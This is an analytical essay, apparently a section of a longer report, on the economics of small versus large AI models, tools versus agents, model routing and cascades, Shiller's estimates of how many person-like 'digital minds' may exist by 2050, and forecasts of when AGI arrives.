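Language models only partly match Drexler's picture. A single network now translates, programs and suggests recipes, though nobody built a separate component for each task. The products built around these networks match it more closely, since developers add separate components to the model.

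Drexler mentions the criticism that many differentiated systems would be expensive to develop. He replies that developers already build broad systems by combining narrower ones, not by dividing up an imagined general system. This explains how a company might build one talking car, but it doesn't show that a thousand separately tested services cost less than one general model that performs all thousand adequately. Automated development could reduce the cost, but the systems doing the developing would have to be very capable themselves.

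Drexler expects bounded services to reach superhuman levels, and he accepts that a translation service could draw on wide knowledge of the world. The typical system in such a future could translate better than any human and do nothing else. Neither view describes this future well, since it is closer to the modest view on generality and to the capable view on skill.

### The case for one general model

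A buyer who uses a general model avoids the cost of building many specialised ones. Suppose a company spends $5,000 to build and test a specialised model for one task, which then costs $0.001 per use, while a general model costs $0.05 per use and works equally well. The specialised model saves 4.9 cents per use, so it pays for itself after about 102,000 uses. A bank that checks millions of payments would save money by building one, but a department that summarises 40 complaints a week would need almost 50 years to recover the $5,000.

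Specialists also need replacing. Langfuse (2025), a company whose software monitors AI applications, found that several of the 20 most-used models of October 2024 had almost disappeared from its data a year later, and it estimates that a model's effective life is about six months. If a company has to rebuild its specialist every six months, the task must come up about 560 times a day to justify the expense. Customers of a general model can switch to a new version by changing a name in their settings, although they still have to test it.

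The forum post *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* takes the opposite view, claiming that, with equal data and computing power, 1,000 different narrow networks would beat a single AGI at any real business or military objective. It offers no measurements. Even if the claim is right about finished systems, it could be a poor guide to what people buy, because somebody has to identify the thousand tasks and build a network for each.

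A general model is also more useful when something unexpected happens. A specialist trained on 50,000 ordinary refund requests may never have seen one from a widow whose husband ordered a gift before he died. Belcak and colleagues discuss the related objection that a larger model of the same generation will always understand language better, even on a narrow task. They answer that developers can train the small model for the task, let it reason for longer, and divide a difficult problem into simple parts. This works when the developer can foresee the parts. Developers can do that for most refund requests, but the company may lose customers if the system mishandles the few exceptions.

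### Tools and agents

Buyers also choose how much a system may do without asking. The charity researcher Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could remain a tool, like Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would carry out the highest-scoring action itself.

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition will push buyers towards agents. Part of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, by which the steps that stay slow limit how much a whole process can speed up. If people account for a share h of the total time, the process can become at most 1/h times faster, even if machines reduce all the other steps to nothing. A trading firm whose human supervisors cause half of the delay can therefore no more than double its speed unless it removes the supervisors.

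People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where players may consult a program, strong human players at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, the human partner's mistakes, including slips with the mouse, increasingly decided games. Customers also often want an outcome more than advice. For example, a driver following directions would often prefer to be driven.

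Branwen adds that agents will be more intelligent as well as more useful, because a system that can choose which data to examine or which experiment to run learns more from the same effort. He also offers a short proof that agents are never worse than tools, since an agent can always decline to act and just answer, as a tool would. The proof leaves out the work of supervising them. A company that gives software access to its bank account has to guard against wrong payments, but it would not have to if the software only drafted them. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents, but he expects the pressure to continue.

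Small errors matter more when a system works autonomously. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) describes Mittal's finding that success on a task falls with the number of steps roughly as if each step had the same chance of going right, and that this chance rises with model size. If a small model gets 98% of steps right, a large one gets 99.5% right, and neither can correct its mistakes, the small model completes 36% of 50-step tasks and the large one 78%. A buyer who wants help with single steps can save money with the small model, but one who wants to hand over the whole task has a strong reason to pay more. This may help explain why small models lost share on OpenRouter while programming agents grew.

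### What a failure costs

These arguments pull in different directions, and a simple formula shows when each one wins:

expected cost per task = price + failure rate × cost of a failure

Suppose a small model costs $0.001 per task and succeeds 90% of the time, while a large one costs $0.05 and succeeds 98% of the time. If each failure costs the buyer L dollars, the average total cost per task is 0.001 + 0.10L for the small model and 0.05 + 0.02L for the large one. The large model is therefore cheaper overall when L is more than 0.049 / 0.08, or about $0.61, even though its price per task is 50 times as high.

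An employee paid $30 an hour earns 61 cents in 73 seconds, so the large model is the better buy whenever that employee would need longer than that to notice and repair a failure. Most mistakes in contracts, invoices and software take longer. A failure in sorting holiday photographs or suggesting the next word costs far less than a cent, so the small model is clearly the better buy for those tasks.

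If both prices fall tenfold, the threshold falls to about $0.06, or seven seconds of the employee's time. Falling prices therefore favour the large model even when both fall at the same rate, because the small model saves less money while the employee's time costs the same.

Better reliability has the opposite effect. If the small model improves to 99% and the large one to 99.8%, the difference in their failure rates shrinks from 8 percentage points to 0.8. At the lower prices, the threshold returns to $0.61. For a fixed task such as transcribing a clear recording, small models may eventually become so reliable that a larger one isn't worth the extra money. But buyers give models harder tasks as they improve, and on those tasks the difference in reliability widens again.

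The formula assumes that whoever pays for the model also bears the consequences of its failures. With a free chatbot, the provider pays for the computing, but the user loses time when an answer about a tax form is wrong. The provider will then choose a cheaper model than the user would, unless bad answers drive users away. This is a reason to expect the default models in free products to remain less capable than falling prices would allow.

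### Cascades and routers

A buyer can also combine the two models in a cascade, where the small model tries every task first and the large one takes over the tasks it fails. If the small model in the example hands over 10 of every 100 tasks, the system makes 110 calls, and the small model handles 100 of them. The whole system can perform about as well as the large model alone, for $0.60 instead of $5.

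The typical model in this system is small if we count calls but large if we count revenue, since the large model accounts for $0.50 of the $0.60. The customer sees only one system, which is about as capable as its strongest part.

A cascade needs a way to detect the small model's errors. If a check catches only half of them, at least 5% of the final answers will be wrong, compared with 2% from the large model alone. Developers can check computer programs relatively easily by running tests, but there is no such test for a summary of a medical history, and checking one properly may take as much ability as writing it.

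A router avoids the wasted first attempts by predicting which model each request needs. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) calculates that a perfect router, which always picked the best model for a request, could match the quality of the best single model at 85% lower cost. If it were optimised for quality instead, it would make 54% fewer errors.

Real routers achieve much less. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested routing methods on a pool of 13 leading models, of which GPT-5 was the best. The most successful method matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost, but several others could not match it at any price. A commercial router from OpenRouter was almost 25% less accurate than GPT-5, even though it had many more models to choose from. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 routers on five benchmarks and also found that their performance levelled off below that of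 a perfect router.

Li and colleagues traced part of the shortfall to questions that only a few models can answer. In a separate test with 20 small models, three or fewer models answered correctly on about 12% of questions. On those questions, two of the leading routers picked a model that answered correctly less than a quarter of the time. The routers seemed to learn broad differences, such as which models are good at mathematics, but little about individual questions.

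A company that can't tell in advance which requests are difficult must either pay for a large model on every request or accept more failures. Given the formula, it is unsurprising that OpenAI stopped routing ChatGPT's free users to reasoning models, because OpenAI pays for the computing but bears only part of the harm from a worse answer.

### Small models in working agents

The closest test of the Nvidia proposal comes from home automation. In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) took an existing open-source agent that controls household devices and divided its work into five kinds of call: working out what the user wants, classifying requests about devices, operating the devices, planning automations and writing code for them. They used 280 cases to test seven models that ran on their own computer and two Anthropic models that ran in the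 cloud.

The best all-round local model and Claude Sonnet 5, the stronger of the cloud models, showed no statistically significant difference on four of the five kinds of call. The exception was writing code, where the local model succeeded in 80% of cases and Sonnet 5 in all of them. The local model did well on ordinary Python, and most of its failures involved the home-automation system's own unusual commands. This fits the argument that larger models handle unfamiliar situations better.

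When everything ran in the cloud, calls that operated devices accounted for 81% of the spending, because each request included a list of every device on the site, about 28,000 tokens long. These calls were the most expensive but not the most difficult, and a local model with 12 billion parameters got 96% of them right.

The researchers then tested the whole agent in a real installation, with a person judging whether the right thing happened. They excluded three cases with unrelated software faults. Of the remaining 43, the agent succeeded in 39 when Sonnet 5 did everything, and also in 39 when Sonnet 5 did only the planning and coding, for 28% of the cloud spending. With local models alone, it succeeded in 35. A few cases either way would change the comparison, but the result supports the central idea of the Nvidia paper.

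The support is weaker for models that are small by Nvidia's standard. The best all-round local model had 26 billion parameters and ran on a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. The best model below 10 billion parameters got 79% of the 280 cases right, compared with 95% for Sonnet 5. Some very small models also failed in ways that matter in a house. When users asked for a device that the site didn't have, one model operated a different one 87% of the time. The smallest model refused every request to operate a device.

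Describing local calls as "free" also ignores the cost of the computer. Suppose it costs $4,000 and a household makes 50 calls a day. At the study's average of 4.3 cents per call, sending everything to the cloud would cost about $2.17 a day, so the computer would take about five years to pay for itself, not counting electricity. A cloud provider can spread the cost of its machines across thousands of homes.

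Programming is harder for small models. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) ran 36 open-weight models on 500 real software problems. The researchers, most of whom work at the chip maker AMD, then simulated a cascade in which Zhipu's 30-billion-parameter GLM-4.7-Flash tried each problem before the 355-billion-parameter GLM-4.7.

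| Time an experienced engineer would need | Solved by the small model | Solved by the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 62% | 77% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 36% | 68% |
| Over 1 hour | 2% | 36% |

The cascade saved 16.4% of the computing time without solving fewer problems. The saving is modest because the small model solved only about 43% of the problems, so the large one had to start again on the rest. The average time per problem also doubled, from 42 to 85 minutes. That delay will bother a developer who is waiting for an answer, though perhaps not one who leaves an agent working overnight.

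The simulation had an advantage over real use, because it passed a problem on whenever the small model's solution failed the benchmark's own tests, and a programmer fixing a new bug often has no complete set of tests. Zhou and colleagues also found that a router given perfect information about each problem's difficulty would have saved only 17.9%. Better prediction would have helped little because the small model's failures were the main expense.

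Small models fall further behind when an agent has to operate business software through a web browser. According to *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), agents using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded at 69% of tasks, while those using two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters succeeded at 25% and 35%. Having the weaker open-weight model type commands instead of clicking through web pages recovered some of the loss, raising its success rate to 46%.

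*Rethinking Scale* (Wang, 2026) compared models below 10 billion parameters working alone, as single agents with tools, and in teams. Single agents with tools gave the best balance of performance and cost, while teams added expense for limited gains. This seems to count against the idea that current small models can build up general ability by working together.

The cost formula converts some of these results into thresholds. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) reports that a large model succeeded 26.7 percentage points more often than a small one on 40 agent tasks, for an extra 2.7 cents per task. Dividing the extra cost by the gain in success rate gives a threshold of about 10 cents. Because there were so few tasks, uncertainty in the success rates alone means the threshold could be anywhere from 7 to 19 cents. The home-automation rows use the researchers' results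 on the 280 cases and treat local calls as free.

| Choice | Extra price per task or call | Failures avoided per 100 | Stronger option wins if a failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | $0.049 | 8 | $0.61 |
| Invented example, prices ten times lower | $0.0049 | 8 | $0.06 |
| Large instead of small model on 40 agent tasks | $0.027 | 26.7 | $0.10 |
| Home automation: cloud model for planning and code, instead of all local | $0.0077 | 2.1 | $0.37 |
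| Home automation: cloud model for everything, instead of only planning and code | $0.036 | 1.5 | $2.37 |

In an office, a failure costs 10 cents if somebody can fix it in 12 seconds. For tasks like those in the third row, almost any employer should pay for the large model. In a home, switching on the wrong lamp annoys its owner for a few seconds, which hardly justifies using the cloud model for every call, though unlocking the wrong door would.

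### What buyers spend their money on

If companies follow this logic, their money should go to strong models for work where mistakes are costly and to cheap ones for everything else. The public figures are consistent with that but too coarse to confirm it. YipitData, which sells market data to investors, reports that cheaper models are gaining ground, but that the largest enterprises still demand frontier models because performance and reliability outweigh the savings from switching.

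Other reports emphasise cheaper models. Langfuse found that application builders rely heavily on small models. According to The Next Web (2026), companies that spend millions of dollars a month on models have begun to choose them by task, cost and control instead of leaderboard rank. These accounts can all be true, since one company may use a frontier model to write its software and a cheap one to label its email.

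The Next Web also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of business applications will include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from under 5%. The forecast is weak evidence about how capable those agents will be, because a specialised product, such as an agent that only processes insurance claims, may use the same model that writes software for another customer.

Data on how much buyers spend on each company's strongest, middle and cheapest models are missing. Published data usually divide the market by developer. For example, Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) uses customer data from the payment company Ramp to report that Anthropic received more than 73% of spending by businesses buying AI tools for the first time. Anthropic sells both cheap and expensive models, so this figure doesn't show which kind those businesses chose.

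Token counts don't show how spending is divided, because prices differ so much between models. If a cheap model processes 90% of a company's tokens and a frontier model that costs 50 times as much per token processes the other 10%, the frontier model accounts for about 85% of the spending. Most tokens could therefore shift to small models while most spending stayed with large ones.

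## Will most person-like AI systems be companions or workers, and how many could be run?

Buyers can choose how person-like a system is as well as how large. A tutoring company might sell a plain program that marks exercises, or a named tutor that remembers last week's lesson and asks how the exam went, and both could run on the same model. On the modest view, many AI systems will be simple companions. Whether that is right depends partly on how many companions and how many workers people will want, and how capable each kind will have to be.

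The most detailed attempt at an answer is *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Derek Shiller estimates the number of person-like AI systems, which he calls digital minds, up to 2050. He makes one estimate from what people might use them for and another from how much computing power will exist to run them. He describes both as speculative, and his ranges span several orders of magnitude. The estimates are useful mainly because he states his assumptions, so others can check them and see how changing them affects the results.

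### Five traits and a score

Shiller defines digital minds by traits that people can observe, and leaves open whether such systems are conscious. He uses five:

- goals, desires or interests that stay consistent over time and across situations
- a stable and distinctive personality
- the ability to find its way around an environment, physical or digital, and act in it in open-ended ways
- the ability to learn, grow and change its beliefs or interests
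- general intelligence, creativity or mental flexibility

A system needs several of these traits but not all of them. Shiller rates each trait as low (1), moderate (2) or high (3), adds up the ratings and calculates a score:

mindedness = (sum of the five ratings)² / 225

The sum can range from 5, which gives 11%, to 15, which gives 100%. He squares it because he thinks the traits reinforce each other. For example, an intelligent system can pursue its goals more effectively. Because of the squaring, a system with a sum of 10 counts as about twice as minded as one with a sum of 7.

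The score is a poor measure of capability. A virtual friend gets 14 points, or 87%. A virtual researcher gets only 9 points, or 36%, because it needs little personality and no lasting goals, although Shiller rates its intelligence as high. If the friend's intelligence were rated low instead of high, it would still get 12 points, or 64%. A large population of digital minds could therefore be very person-like without being very capable.

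Shiller counts relationships and roles, regardless of the hardware behind them. Under this method, one model on one group of chips that talks to a hundred people as a hundred different friends counts as a hundred digital minds. This is close to counting one continuing instance per user, which works well for companions but is harder to apply to an office system that splits a job among 50 temporary copies and deletes them an hour later.

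### How many would people want?

To estimate demand, Shiller considers 17 possible uses, from virtual friends and robot nannies to military drones and replicas of the dead. For each use, he sets ranges for when a good enough product will appear, how many people might want one, how many will buy it at first, how quickly sales will grow and where they will level off. He also sets the share of products that will be person-like enough to count. A computer program draws a random value from each range, calculates the number of systems in each year, and repeats this many times.

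Robot pets are an example of how a single run works. The model assigns a 50% chance that a good robot pet appears in about 2028 to 2032, and a 50% chance that none ever does. In a run where one does appear, there might be 2 billion pet owners in the world, of whom 15%, or 300 million, are plausible customers. If 1% of these buy at launch, there are 3 million owners in the first year. If ownership then grows by 70% a year up to a ceiling of 20% of plausible customers, it reaches 60 million people about six years later. At an average of 1.2 each, they own 72 million robot pets.

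Adding up the results for all the uses gives these totals:

| Year | Sum of medians | Sum of means | Sum of 97.5th percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 43 billion |
| 2050 | 1.34 billion | 12.1 billion | 91 billion |

The means are much higher than the medians because some products may never exist but would be extremely numerous if they did. Suppose there is a 60% chance that nobody uses person-like virtual employees and a 40% chance that companies use 3 billion of them. The median is then zero and the mean is 1.2 billion. Shiller's results for virtual employees are similar, with a median of zero in every year and a mean of 1.26 billion in 2050. He accepts that AI will do office work but doubts that the systems doing it will have stable personalities and identities,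 since a set of specialised programs might do the same work without resembling a person.

Friends, tutors and roleplay characters have higher medians because present technology is almost good enough for them and because customers are paying partly for a personality. But their numbers are limited by the number of customers, since few people want twenty close friends who all expect to talk every week. A drug company, by contrast, might use a million virtual researchers if each one paid for itself. Simulated persons, who would live in virtual worlds for entertainment or research, aren't limited by the number of customers either, because one person with enough computing power could create a city of them.

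| Kind of system | Intelligence | Mindedness | Median in 2050 | Mean in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal assistants | High | 54% | 808 million, or far fewer | 1.36 billion, or far fewer |
| Tutors, coaches and therapists | Moderate | 28% | 808 million, or far fewer | 1.36 billion, or far fewer |
| Virtual friends | High | 87% | 170 million | 1.11 billion |
| Roleplay characters | Moderate | 64% | 119 million | 2.47 billion |
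| Robot pets | Moderate | 87% | 104 million | 262 million |
| Virtual pets | Moderate | 54% | 86 million | 369 million |
| Virtual researchers | High | 36% | 0.4 million | 862 million |
| Virtual employees | High | 36% | 0 | 1.26 billion |
| Simulated persons | High | 87% | 0 | 3.59 billion |

In the top two rows, Shiller gives the same numbers for assistants as for tutors, coaches and therapists in every year, presumably because of a copying error. His totals make sense only if one of the two rows should be much smaller. In 2035, for instance, all the other uses add up to 49 million, and adding only one of the 204 million rows gives the published total of 253 million.

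The error matters because either assistants or tutors make up about 60% of the median total for 2050, and it is unclear which. Shiller classes assistants as workers with high intelligence and tutors as social systems with moderate intelligence. His summary lists "personal secretaries" among the leading kinds, which suggests that the 60% are assistants, but another passage names educational systems instead. About three quarters of the median population has high intelligence if the 60% are assistants, but only about one in seven does if they are tutors.

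Companions in the ordinary sense (friends, pets and roleplay characters) make up about 36% of the median total and 35% of the mean. Most of the other systems in the median total help one person with errands or learning. In the mean, employees, researchers and simulated persons account for 47%. Shiller's claim that consumer systems dominate the median case is therefore right, but many of those systems would be more like a secretary or a teacher than a friend.

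### Problems with the totals

The sum of several medians can differ from the median of the total. Suppose three products each have an independent 40% chance of reaching a billion units and otherwise stay at zero. Each has a median of zero, so the medians add up to zero. But the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, and the median of the total is a billion. Several of Shiller's uses resemble these products, so the true median for 2050 is probably higher than 1.34 billion.

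The high column has the opposite fault, because adding it up assumes that every use reaches its 97.5th percentile at once. That is a reasonable approximation only if the same causes drive all the uses. Shiller accepts that the uses may be linked, since people who grow comfortable with a virtual friend may also welcome a virtual therapist. The uses may also replace each other, because one system could be somebody's friend, therapist and secretary. Means are safer to add up, since the mean of a total always equals the sum of the means.

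Shiller's definition also produces some odd results for the near future. His median estimate for the number of virtual friends in 2030 is 437,000, although he notes that Replika and Character.AI already claim millions of users. He excludes most of today's companions because they repeat themselves, forget the relationship or fall out of character. A small improvement in memory could therefore add millions of digital minds to the count even if the number of users stayed the same.

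A count of systems also leaves out how much each one does. Shiller's second measure multiplies the number of systems by their hours of activity and their mindedness score. He assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week, while a researcher works continuously at ten times human speed. On this measure, one researcher counts as much as 116 friends. With the mean numbers for 2050, researchers and simulated persons, as groups, would each outweigh friends by about 90 to 1. Friends and robot pets lead only with the median numbers.

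These totals don't show what the typical AI system is like, because Shiller counts only person-like systems. He points out that people already use AI to write code, produce text and answer questions without needing it to have an ongoing personality. If the world's phones, cars and appliances contained 20 billion narrow AI features, even 12 billion digital minds would be a minority of installed AI systems.

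### Does a companion have to be simple?

Shiller rates companions quite differently from the modest view, which treats them as examples of limited AI. He thinks a virtual friend needs high intelligence to hold an interesting conversation, notice how somebody feels and give useful support in many situations. He rates the intelligence robot pets need as moderate because people don't expect them to converse, though they have to find their way around a home and respond to their owners. He also rates roleplay characters as moderate, since they have to improvise within a part but don't act in the wider world.

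These ratings are weaker evidence for the capable view than they seem. Shiller decides what a good friend would need and counts only the products that meet that standard. If 900 million people talked to simple companions and 100 million to sophisticated ones, he would count only the 100 million and could still rate virtual friends as highly intelligent. He also does not define "high" relative to an ordinary adult. His estimate shows that a market for capable companions could exist, but not what share of all companions they would be.

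Simple artificial companions can sell well. Tamagotchi, a keyring-sized virtual pet that owners fed by pressing buttons, and its competitors sold hundreds of millions of units. Anki, which made the more sophisticated home robot Vector, shut down after spending almost $200 million. But a Tamagotchi is a game that most owners abandon within weeks, and people may want more from a companion they confide in for years.

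The cost of a strong model is a smaller obstacle for companions than for many office tasks, because people read and speak slowly. If a companion writes 5,000 tokens an hour and the model costs $10 per million tokens written, six hours of conversation a week would cost 30 cents. The model also has to reread some of the shared history before each reply, which might raise the cost to two or three dollars a week. A subscriber who pays $20 a month could cover that, but a free service that earns a few cents per user from advertising could not. Companions may therefore divide into capable ones for people who pay and simpler ones for everyone else, much as ChatGPT's plans do.

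Companion services rarely publish which models they use. Character.AI began with its own models and announced in 2024 that it would rely more on other developers' models. Roleplay accounts for about half of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter, much of it on large models, but companion app users normally can't choose their model.

Shiller adds that the leading AI companies could turn their main chatbots into effective friends but have put little effort into it. He expects an independent company to do this as models get cheaper. It would only need to rent a frontier model, rather than train one, and add a persona and a good memory. Companions would then become more capable shortly after capable general models became cheaper.

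Laws could affect the number of companions more than their ability. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to make clear that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. These rules don't limit how intelligent a companion may be. The rule on suicidal thoughts may favour stronger models, because people often express such thoughts indirectly. Age limits, however, reduce the number of users. In late 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters.

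Public attitudes may have a larger effect than these rules. If people dislike person-like AI, Shiller expects companies to give their systems blander personalities and generic names, and to make robots look more mechanical. If people like it, companies might give even an operating system a charming character to keep customers loyal. Either response could greatly change the number of digital minds without any change to the underlying models.

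### How much computing power would there be?

Shiller's supply estimate uses a short formula:

number of minds = world computing power × share used for digital minds ÷ computing power per mind

He measures computing power in floating-point operations per second, which are simple sums on numbers of limited precision. For 2025 he starts from Nvidia's announcement that it had sold 3.5 million of its newest Blackwell chips. He assumes that these were 75% of Nvidia's output and that Nvidia had 80% of the market, so they made up 60% of the world's new supply. That implies just under 6 million new chips worldwide, which he rounds down to about 5 million, with a combined peak of roughly 10²² operations a second. He leaves out older chips, but expects this to matter little because production is growing so fast.

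In his moderate scenario, spending on AI chips rises tenfold by 2032, to about $1 trillion a year. Computing power per dollar doubles three times in eight years and once more in the next five. World capacity reaches 6.16 × 10²³ operations a second in 2030 and 3.25 × 10²⁵ in 2050. The 2050 figure is very uncertain. Across his scenarios, the most optimistic estimate is 14 times the most conservative one for 2030 and about 30,000 times for 2050.

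Electricity supply doesn't rule out the moderate scenario. Shiller calculates that 1% of the world's electricity could power about 10²³ operations a second on current chips, a sixth of the scenario's figure for 2030. He also reports that chips are becoming about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, their output per watt would be 5.4 times higher after five years, and the scenario would need a little over 1% of today's electricity.

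The share of this capacity that digital minds will use is mostly a guess. Shiller considers values from 0.001% to 10% and finds 0.001% to 0.1% most plausible. The lower end would fit a world where a few person-like systems supervise many specialised tools, and 10% would fit one where imitating the human brain is among the best ways to build general AI.

For the computing power per mind, he uses both language models and brains. Llama-2 7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, has 7 billion parameters. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and Shiller treats 100 tokens as one second of thought:

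2 × 7 billion × 100 = 1.4 trillion operations

A share of 0.01% in 2030 would then run 44 million minds at once. For the human brain, he uses Joe Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, from a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy that reviewed several methods. At that rate, the same computing power would run only 62,000 minds.

The table repeats the calculation for other years and adds Llama-3 405B, a much larger Meta model. Shiller's figure for this model is 8 × 10¹⁴ operations, but his formula gives 8.1 × 10¹³, a tenth as much, so the table uses the corrected value. The mistake makes it look as if a large language model needs about as much computation as a human brain, when it needs only a twelfth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain.

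| Standard for one mind | Operations a second | Minds in 2030 | Minds in 2035 | Minds in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 1.4 × 10¹² | 44 million | 532 million | 2.3 billion |
| Llama-3 405B, corrected | 8.1 × 10¹³ | 760,000 | 9.2 million | 40 million |
| Human brain | 10¹⁵ | 62,000 | 745,000 | 3.3 million |

### Why brain operations don't measure ability

Estimates like Carlsmith's have to convert brain activity into computer operations, because brains do not do arithmetic on stored numbers. Suppose a brain has 100 trillion connections, each passes on one signal a second, and each signal is worth ten operations. The total is then 10¹⁵ operations a second. It would be a tenth of that if a signal is worth only one operation, and could be a hundred times more than 10¹⁵ if a signal's exact timing and the surrounding chemistry matter. Much of the brain controls the body, and Shiller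 suggests that the parts needed for a mind might require only 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ operations a second.

Even a perfect translation would measure a system's hardware rather than its skill. According to Shiller's table of chips, one Nvidia H100 can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, twice Carlsmith's estimate for a brain. That doesn't make every H100 as able as two people, because its ability depends on the model it runs. A 7-billion-parameter model in 2035 could be far more capable than Llama-2 7B, released in 2023, without needing more computing power. The table's top row therefore doesn't have to describe simple minds, and a system with a brain's computing power could still be worse than a person at learning a job.

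The standard of 100 tokens a second is also generous for a companion. In 2025, ChatGPT users sent 2.6 billion messages a day. At 500 tokens for each message and its reply, that is about 15 million tokens a second. By Shiller's standard, this equals only 150,000 minds running around the clock, though the service had 700 million users. The same computing power can support far more relationships than simultaneous minds because most companions are idle for most of the week.

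On the other hand, Shiller overstates the available computing power by counting chips at their peak speed, which they almost never reach. When a language model writes one token after another, the chip often has to wait for the model's parameters to arrive from memory, so much of its arithmetic capacity sits idle. People also tend to talk to companions at similar times. If evening demand is three times the daily average, the provider needs three times as many chips as it would if demand were constant, though it can rent them out for other work at night.

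### Where computing power becomes a limit

Shiller concludes that computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of digital minds. This is convincing for companions, because a virtual friend used for six hours a week is active less than 4% of the time. Suppose that all 1.34 billion digital minds in the median total for 2050 are active for the same share of the time, and that each needs as much computing power as a human brain. On average, 48 million would be active at once, using about 0.15% of the moderate scenario's capacity. An evening peak three times as high would use less than 0.5%.

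Unlike companions, workers can run continuously, without pausing for sleep or a user's absence. The mean estimate for 2050 is 862 million researchers at ten times human speed, 3.59 billion simulated persons and 1.26 billion employees, all running continuously. At brain scale, the researchers alone would need 27% of the world's peak computing capacity, and the three groups together would need 41%, four times the highest share Shiller considers. If each needed only as much computing power as Llama-2 7B, the three groups would use less than 0.1%.

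The computing power each system needs therefore heavily affects the number of person-like workers but hardly affects the number of companions. If capable workers need large models and long reasoning, companies will run fewer of them and save them for valuable work. Epoch AI observes that demand for tokens appears to be growing faster than supply, which suggests that companies already face such choices. A shortage would also raise the price of companions, but customers who talk for a few hours a week could keep using a strong model for a tiny fraction of an office worker's salary.

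### Will AI workers be like people?

Whether workers outnumber companions among digital minds depends more on what kind of AI systems do the work than on how much work AI does. Shiller contrasts two possibilities. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagined an economy run by software copies of human minds, which would be persons in almost every respect. Companies could instead give most work to specialised tools with no sense of self, supervised by a few agents that set priorities.

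There are reasons to expect some AI workers to be person-like. Language models pick up human manners from the human writing they are trained on. Colleagues and customers may find it easier to deal with a system that has a steady character and remembers earlier conversations. A system that can manage a project for months also needs consistent goals and the ability to learn, two of Shiller's five traits. Current systems are weak at learning on the job, which may make them less person-like as well as less useful.

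The reasons to doubt that AI workers will be person-like are mostly commercial. A company gains little from giving a personality to a system that checks invoices, and staff might object to switching it off if it had a name and a history. Shiller also mentions that sellers would not want their products to look like slaves. Nor does a system need a personality to do complex tasks well. His example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which pursued goals skilfully without seeming like a person.

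If person-like workers prove useful, their number could grow much faster than the number of companions. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, warns that because software is easy to copy, the population of conscious systems could explode very rapidly if somebody has an incentive to build them. It adds that the designs that produce consciousness may have little or no commercial value. Growth in the number of person-like systems in general also depends on an incentive to build them. Easy copying lowers the cost of adding virtual employees, but a company will add more only if it has work for them and prefers them to tools.

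*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 experts, also found that many expect fast growth. The median probabilities were 90% that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that somebody will eventually create one. The questionnaire, *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), defines digital minds more strictly than Shiller does, as computer systems capable of subjective experience, so a companion without subjective experience would not count.

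The researchers asked participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answer was that digital minds could match the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. Welfare capacity means, roughly, how well or badly their lives could go in total, so 100 million minds would be enough if each had ten times a human's capacity. If each had a human's capacity and the first appeared in 2030, the median answer would imply a billion digital minds by 2035, about four times Shiller's summed median for that year but less than half of his mean.

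In *Futures with Digital Minds*, 89% of survey participants thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. If they are right, human-level AI will probably exist before any conscious system, including a companion with limited abilities but real feelings. *Futures with Digital Minds* cautions that these answers may partly reflect confidence that AGI is near, combined with uncertainty about when digital minds will follow. Participants disagreed about what share of digital minds developers would design specifically for social interaction with people.

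## When do forecasters expect human-level systems, and how long until they are in general use?

Most experts Caviola and Saad surveyed expect AGI to arrive before any conscious machine, but forecasters disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, partly because they define it differently. Some expect AI that can replace programmers by about 2028, while others expect human-level AI around 2050 or later. These forecasts are for the first such system. The typical system in use can match it only after the developer releases it, someone makes the same ability cheap, and customers start using it.

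### Forecasts of the first system

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses one of the most demanding definitions of AGI. The system must be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in the job. It may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In April and May 2026 the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, about AGI timelines.

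The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If this happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. The experts' 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. With that chance included, the probability by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

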